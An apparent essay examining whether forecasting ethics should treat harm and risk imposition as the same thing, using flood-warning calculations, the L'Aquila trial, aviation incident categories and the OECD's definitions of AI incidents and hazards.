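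A resident who had heard only the cautious statement, that a strong earthquake was improbable but couldn't be ruled out, would have known roughly what chance they were taking, and the choice would have been much more their own. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a range of possible results leaves more of the decision to other people than one who gives a single confident figure. But one expert in the interviews observed that people tend to look at the single figure and ignore the range. A forecaster who knows this can't avoid all responsibility by putting the range in small print.

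Often the person in danger makes no choice. The villagers who get no aid never saw the forecast, because the aid agency relied on it for them. Both the agency and the forecaster can have imposed a risk on the villagers. The agency deserves most of the blame if it ignored the forecaster's warning that the figures were unreliable, but it may have done nothing wrong if the forecaster hid the problem. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues propose that forecasters publish a "model card" listing the data, assumptions and limits behind their forecasts and naming a person or organisation accountable for them.

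Italy has tried to separate the work of assessing risks from the work of informing the public about them. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2012, recorded by the Camera dei deputati, a speaker said that the Civil Protection Department was now responsible for informing the public. A commission of experts would deliberate without the department and then issue a statement. This makes it easier to tell whether a bad warning came from the science or from the officials who passed it on.

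When hostile forces use a forecast to attack fleeing families, the attackers are plainly the main wrongdoers. But a forecaster who could have foreseen the attack and still published the exact places where the families would gather also exposed them to it. The researchers suggest limiting who can see the details of such forecasts. Aid workers could still receive them, while the public version might name only the region.

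An analyst whose forecast starts a bank run may be more responsible for it than the depositors who act on the forecast. Each depositor who withdraws their savings makes the bank's collapse only very slightly more likely, and is acting sensibly if everyone else is withdrawing too. The analyst's announcement prompts them all to withdraw at once. If the bank was sound, the analyst put every depositor's money at risk. If it was already close to failing, the analyst still made a sudden collapse more likely, but the depositors would have had good reason to complain if the analyst had known and not told them.

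## Should forecasting ethics treat harm and risk imposition as the same thing?

If the bank survives the run, the analyst has put the depositors' money at risk, but they have lost none of it. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues briefly discuss cases like this. They observe that harm and the imposition of risk are not always easy to separate, and that scholars disagree about whether imposing a risk is itself a harm. To simplify their analysis, they treat the two as "interchangeable for now".

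The sentence appears in both the 2024 version of the study and the 2025 revision. Hyndman's website lists the retitled version under July 2026 in its *Recent updates*, and criticisms of the simplification apply to that version only if it keeps the sentence. According to Travis Greene's staff profile at Copenhagen Business School, the retitled project bases its list of harms on the interviews and on philosophical theories of harm, so it still needs some view of what harm is.

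### Conflicts within the study

The simplification fits awkwardly with the study's own definition of harm, which requires a setback to someone's interests. Suppose a careless forecaster misses the danger of a flood, no warning goes out, and the river stays within its banks. The forecaster has imposed a risk on the people who live beside the river. But their homes and health are untouched, so the forecast set back their interests only if safety is itself one of those interests. Finkelstein and Perry disagree about whether it is. The study's definition leaves this open, but treating harm and risk imposition as interchangeable assumes, without an argument, that safety is such an interest.

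The researchers have a partial reply, because they call harm a "cluster concept" that covers several related ideas, including damage, wrongful treatment and the defeat of an interest. A careless forecast may be wrongful treatment whether or not the river floods. But if harm meant only wrongful treatment, some of the study's own examples, such as a patient's dread of a correctly predicted illness, would no longer be harms.

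The study's next paragraph, on moral luck, suggests that the scientists convicted after the L'Aquila earthquake arguably had bad moral luck. That makes sense only if harm and risk imposition are different, because luck affected whether people died but not how great a risk the scientists had imposed when they spoke. If imposing the risk was itself the harm, the harm was complete before the earthquake and luck could not have affected it.

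The researchers also give "Harm vs. Imposition of Risk" its own row in a table of questions that a theory of forecasting harm should answer. In that row, they ask whether a harmful act must have observable consequences. This is slightly different from asking whether imposing a risk is itself a harm, because harm can occur without anyone observing it. An employer who secretly uses a health forecast to pass someone over for promotion has harmed them even if nobody notices.

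Calling harm and risk imposition interchangeable is also a stronger claim than saying that risk can be a harm. Someone who thinks it is bad to be in danger will normally still think it is worse to be killed. So people on both sides of the philosophical debate have reason to reject the simplification as a literal claim. The researchers don't offer it as one, so it is fairer to judge it by its usefulness.

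### A possible defence

The only reason the researchers give for the simplification is simplicity. Any fuller defence is a reconstruction, and they might not accept all of it.

Forecasting ethics could start from the fact that forecasters choose a model or decide how to word a warning before anyone knows the outcome. At that point, they can consider only how much harm the forecast might do. They can reduce harm only by reducing risk, so it makes no practical difference which one they aim to reduce.

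Forecasters can also learn from near misses. A model that underestimates floods has the same fault even in a dry week, and a forecaster who looks only at fatal floods will take longer to find it. Many forecasters never hear what resulted from their forecasts. One of the study's experts pointed out that a forecaster who gets no reply can't know whether the forecast did any harm. If the researchers had asked only about confirmed harm, they would have missed many of these cases.

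The last part of the defence is that, over many forecasts, the total expected harm should roughly equal the harm that occurs, so an organisation that tracks either one will usually get about the same result.

### A hundred missed warnings

Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that a river will flood a small town tonight. A careless forecaster reads the wrong month's rainfall and announces 5%. The town issues a warning only if the forecast chance is at least 10%, so it issues none. A flood would kill ten people who would have left in time if warned. Leaving aside the trouble of an evacuation, the mistake adds two expected deaths (0.2 × 10).

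Suppose the forecaster makes the same mistake 100 times, for different towns on different nights. The expected number of deaths is 200 (100 × 2). About 20 of the rivers will flood and each flood will kill ten people, so the actual number should also be about 200. There is roughly a 97% chance that the death toll will be between 120 and 280. Someone who treats the risk as the harm and someone who counts only deaths will therefore largely agree about how bad the forecaster's work is and how much is worth spending to improve it.

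Analysts agree only if each counts either expected deaths or actual deaths, not both. Adding the 200 expected deaths to the 200 actual deaths gives 400, which is double counting. Treating harm and risk imposition as the same thing makes this mistake easier, because an analyst could list "exposed to a flood" and "killed by a flood" as two harms of the same forecast.

The totals also agree only if there are many forecasts and their results are independent. If all 100 towns were on one river and always flooded together, there would be a 20% chance of 1,000 deaths and an 80% chance of none. With only ten towns on separate rivers, there is about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none floods and the forecaster's record would show no harm.

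Finally, the 20% has to be right. Suppose only six of the 100 rivers flood, and 60 people die. If each river really had a 20% chance of flooding, six or fewer would flood less than once in 10,000 tries. It is far more likely that the evidence overstated the danger or that somebody misread it. An organisation can detect such an error only by comparing the expected total with the actual one, which it can't do if it has recorded both as "harm".

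### When there is only one forecast

On a single night, either ten people die or nobody does, so the death toll is never the expected two. The careless forecaster and a competent one in another town both announce a 5% chance of a flood, but the evidence supports that figure only in the second town. Neither town sends a warning.

| Forecast | What the river does | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Is the forecaster at fault? |
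|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless: says 5%, evidence supports 20% | Floods | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Careless: says 5%, evidence supports 20% | Doesn't flood | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| Competent: says 5%, evidence supports 5% | Floods | 0.5 | 10 | No |
| Competent: says 5%, evidence supports 5% | Doesn't flood | 0.5 | 0 | No |

Expected deaths and actual deaths cannot replace each other as measures. If we measure harm by expected deaths, the careless forecast did as much harm when the river stayed low as when the river flooded and killed ten people. It also did more harm on the night when nobody died than the competent forecast did on the night of the flood. But the careless forecaster who got lucky did no worse than the competent one if we count only actual deaths.

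The simplification can also lead to bad inferences. Someone might infer from the lack of injuries that the careless forecaster put nobody in danger, or from the ten deaths that the competent forecaster must have been careless. Many scientists thought the trial court in L'Aquila had made the second error.

### Where the simplification does little damage

The study's main purpose is to list the ways forecasts can do harm, and the simplification suits this well enough. A list of hazards should include whatever could plausibly go wrong. Many of the experts' remarks were about what a forecast could do rather than what it had done, and counting only completed harm would have excluded them.

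Even so, the list becomes less clear. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, criticise a Microsoft taxonomy for classifying "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm. The forecasting study uses the same category name for hurricanes that turned where forecasters hadn't expected. An inadequate fail-safe can lead to an injury but isn't one, so listing both may repeat the same problem.

Pownall and Kanayama worry that companies can use talk of risks to distract people from harm that has already happened. This is plausible, but their examples show confused terminology, and none shows a company or legislature acting badly because of it. Their definition of risks as negative impacts that "will occur" also needs correcting, because many risks never result in any impact.

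The simplification is also useful for setting standards. The researchers suggest sorting the uses of forecasting into tiers, with more scrutiny for areas such as health care and humanitarian aid, where mistakes could do the most damage. Someone has to assign these tiers before any harm occurs, and it would be foolish to keep flood forecasts in the lowest tier until a flood had killed people.

The same goes for choosing methods. Suppose a forecasting office has 1,000 nights a year on which the evidence supports a 20% chance of a flood like the one in the example. The office misses the danger on 10% of those nights with its old model and would miss it on 5% with a new one. That is 200 expected deaths a year with the old model (1,000 × 0.1 × 2) and 100 with the new one. The office has a strong reason to switch without waiting to see how many people die.

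But none of this requires calling a risk a harm. Perry and Finkelstein could do the same calculation and recommend the same model. The simplification doesn't change the recommendation here, which depends only on expected harm.

### Where it misleads

In a 2025 talk, Rostami-Tabar and colleagues put compensation first among their topics for future research, and treating harm and risk imposition as the same thing would cause the most trouble there. If the river floods after the careless forecast, ten people die. If it doesn't flood, Adar and Perry might award those ten people a token sum for the danger, but few people would think they should get as much as their families would have received for their deaths.

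The researchers suggest that an organisation whose forecasts do only trivial harm, for example through small errors in the supply of inessential goods, could make up for it by contributing to society in other ways, much as companies offset their carbon emissions by planting trees. Expected harm is a sensible basis for such a scheme, because nobody knows which customers went without and the money wouldn't go to them anyway. The researchers are right to limit the idea to trivial cases, because it would be a poor way to deal with serious harm. Trees can absorb some of the carbon that a company emits, and so prevent some of the damage, but a donation to a hospital does nothing for the ten families.

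They also suggest that consent to a risk could in principle make the resulting harm legitimate, as it can in clinical experiments. This depends on what people consented to. Residents might agree that the town should send a warning only when the chance of a flood is at least 10%, because more frequent alarms would disrupt their lives. They would have little complaint against the competent forecaster, even if the river flooded. But they would have accepted only the risk that remains when forecasters do their jobs properly, so their consent wouldn't cover the careless forecast.

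An apology also has to be for something in particular. If the river floods, the careless forecaster should apologise to the families for the deaths. If it doesn't, the forecaster should admit the mistake to the residents and apologise for putting them in danger. The competent forecaster can say they are sorry about a flood, but has nothing to apologise for.

Blame is more complicated, because people disagree about how much it should depend on outcomes. Zimmerman would say that the careless forecaster is equally to blame on both nights, but is responsible for ten deaths on only one of them. We can't state this view without distinguishing the deaths from the risk. The researchers make the same distinction later in the study, when they suggest that forecasters who took all reasonable precautions might not be liable for any harm that follows. The competent forecaster on the night of the flood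 is an example, since there was great harm but no unjustified risk.

The simplification is least suitable for counting past damage. In the example of 100 forecasts, 1,000 people were in danger and about 200 of them died. If a journalist asked how many people the forecasts had harmed, the simplification would allow either number. Sometimes the harm can only be estimated, as with the errors in American temperature forecasts, but the economists who studied those errors were still estimating deaths. A count of everyone exposed to a bad temperature forecast would include almost the whole country.

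### Accidents and near misses in aviation

Aviation already has separate categories for events that cause harm and events that only risk it. Under international rules, an event is an accident if, for example, someone is killed or seriously hurt or the aircraft needs major repairs. A serious incident is one in which there was a high probability of an accident. According to the rules, the difference between the two "lies only in the result".

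*30 years of investigating Serious Incidents* (2025), a review by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, describes a Boeing 737 that took off from Belfast in July 2017. The flight computer had an outside temperature of −52°C instead of the actual 16°C, so the engines delivered only 60% of their maximum thrust. The plane barely got off the ground, hit a runway light 36 cm tall, and flew on to Corfu. The investigators concluded that it had avoided a further collision only because there were no obstacles or high ground ahead. If an engine had failed at the wrong moment, the result could have been catastrophic. The investigators made six safety recommendations, although the only damage was to the light.

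Between mid-2003 and mid-2023, the AAIB investigated 126 accidents and 279 incidents, serious or otherwise, involving commercial and emergency flights. It made recommendations after 65 of the accidents (52%) and 116 of the incidents (42%). Because there were so many more incidents, they accounted for most of the investigations that led to recommendations. A recommendation doesn't necessarily save a life, and the AAIB is describing its own work. But it gives good reasons why incidents are easier to learn from: the aircraft is usually intact, the crew can explain what they did, and there is less pressure to find someone to blame.

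This supports the part of the defence about near misses, but not treating harm and risk as interchangeable. Investigators ask the same questions about accidents and serious incidents but count them separately. People would learn little about how dangerous flying is from a total that combined the Belfast flight with a crash that killed everyone on board.

The categories needn't limit what people investigate, either. In 2013, an empty Boeing 787 caught fire while parked at Heathrow. The fire was neither an accident nor a serious incident under the rules, but the chief inspector treated it as a serious incident, and the investigation produced 14 recommendations.

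Investigators can judge how serious a near miss was without putting an exact number on it. AAIA, Hong Kong's air accident investigator, asks whether the event could credibly have become an accident, and then which defences worked or remained, ignoring those that failed. If an accident was credible and only luck or one weak defence prevented it, the incident was serious.

Forecasters could ask the same questions about a missed warning. Suppose the town also has a siren that sounds when the river rises, and nine times out of ten it works and gives everyone time to leave. The careless forecast then adds 0.2 expected deaths (0.2 × 0.1 × 10) instead of two. The town is in much less danger because of the siren, even though the forecaster was just as careless.

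Even a simple count of deaths needs rules. SKYbrary, an online reference on aviation safety, notes that the international definition of a fatal injury is one that causes death within 30 days of the accident. This rule exists only to keep the statistics uniform. Forecasters would need a similar rule to decide whether to count a resident who dies of an infection several weeks after a flood.

### A similar division for AI

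The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed much the same division for artificial intelligence. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an "AI hazard" as one in which it could plausibly do so, which includes near misses. The proposal draws on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, many of which define incidents by actual harm, potential harm or both.

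The proposal blurs the boundary by counting violations of human rights and breaches of some legal duties as harms. If people have a legal right not to be exposed to a certain danger, exposing them to it is an incident even if nobody gets hurt. The residents near Naples won their case without proving that the waste had made any of them ill, so a similar case involving AI would probably count as an incident. A forecasting organisation that copied the scheme would have to decide whether to count violated rights as outcomes. Listing them separately from injuries and losses would be clearer.

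The scheme also grades hazards by how bad the result could be, but not by how likely it is. Under it, a 1% chance of a death and a 60% chance of one are both serious hazards, as long as they are plausible. Perset and Aranda themselves describe risk as depending on probability and severity, so it would make sense to record both.

### Keeping three records

For each important forecast, an organisation could record the probability of harm on the evidence available, how severe the harm would be, and what happened. For the careless forecast on the night without a flood, the entries would be 20%, ten deaths, and no deaths. The organisation would multiply the probability by the severity when choosing between models, and would start with what happened when deciding whom to compensate for an injury. To judge the forecaster, it would compare the 20% with the 5% the forecaster announced.

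The probability is the hardest of these to get right. The careless forecaster wrote down 5%, so the correct figure will be found only if somebody checks the work. If they check it after a flood, they will probably rate the danger higher, as people did when they knew the boy in the bath had died. The organisation should therefore save the data the forecaster had, and ask a reviewer for a probability before telling them whether the river flooded. It should also review some forecasts that seemed to turn out well.

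The records should show which forecasts depend on the same river or the same model. Otherwise, someone reading 100 entries of two expected deaths each might miss a one in five chance that 1,000 people will die in one night.

The model cards that the researchers propose would be a good place to record the probability and the severity. The outcome has to come from the people who used the forecast, which is another reason to ask them for feedback, as the researchers advise. Some will never reply, and the organisation should record their outcomes as unknown, not as zero.
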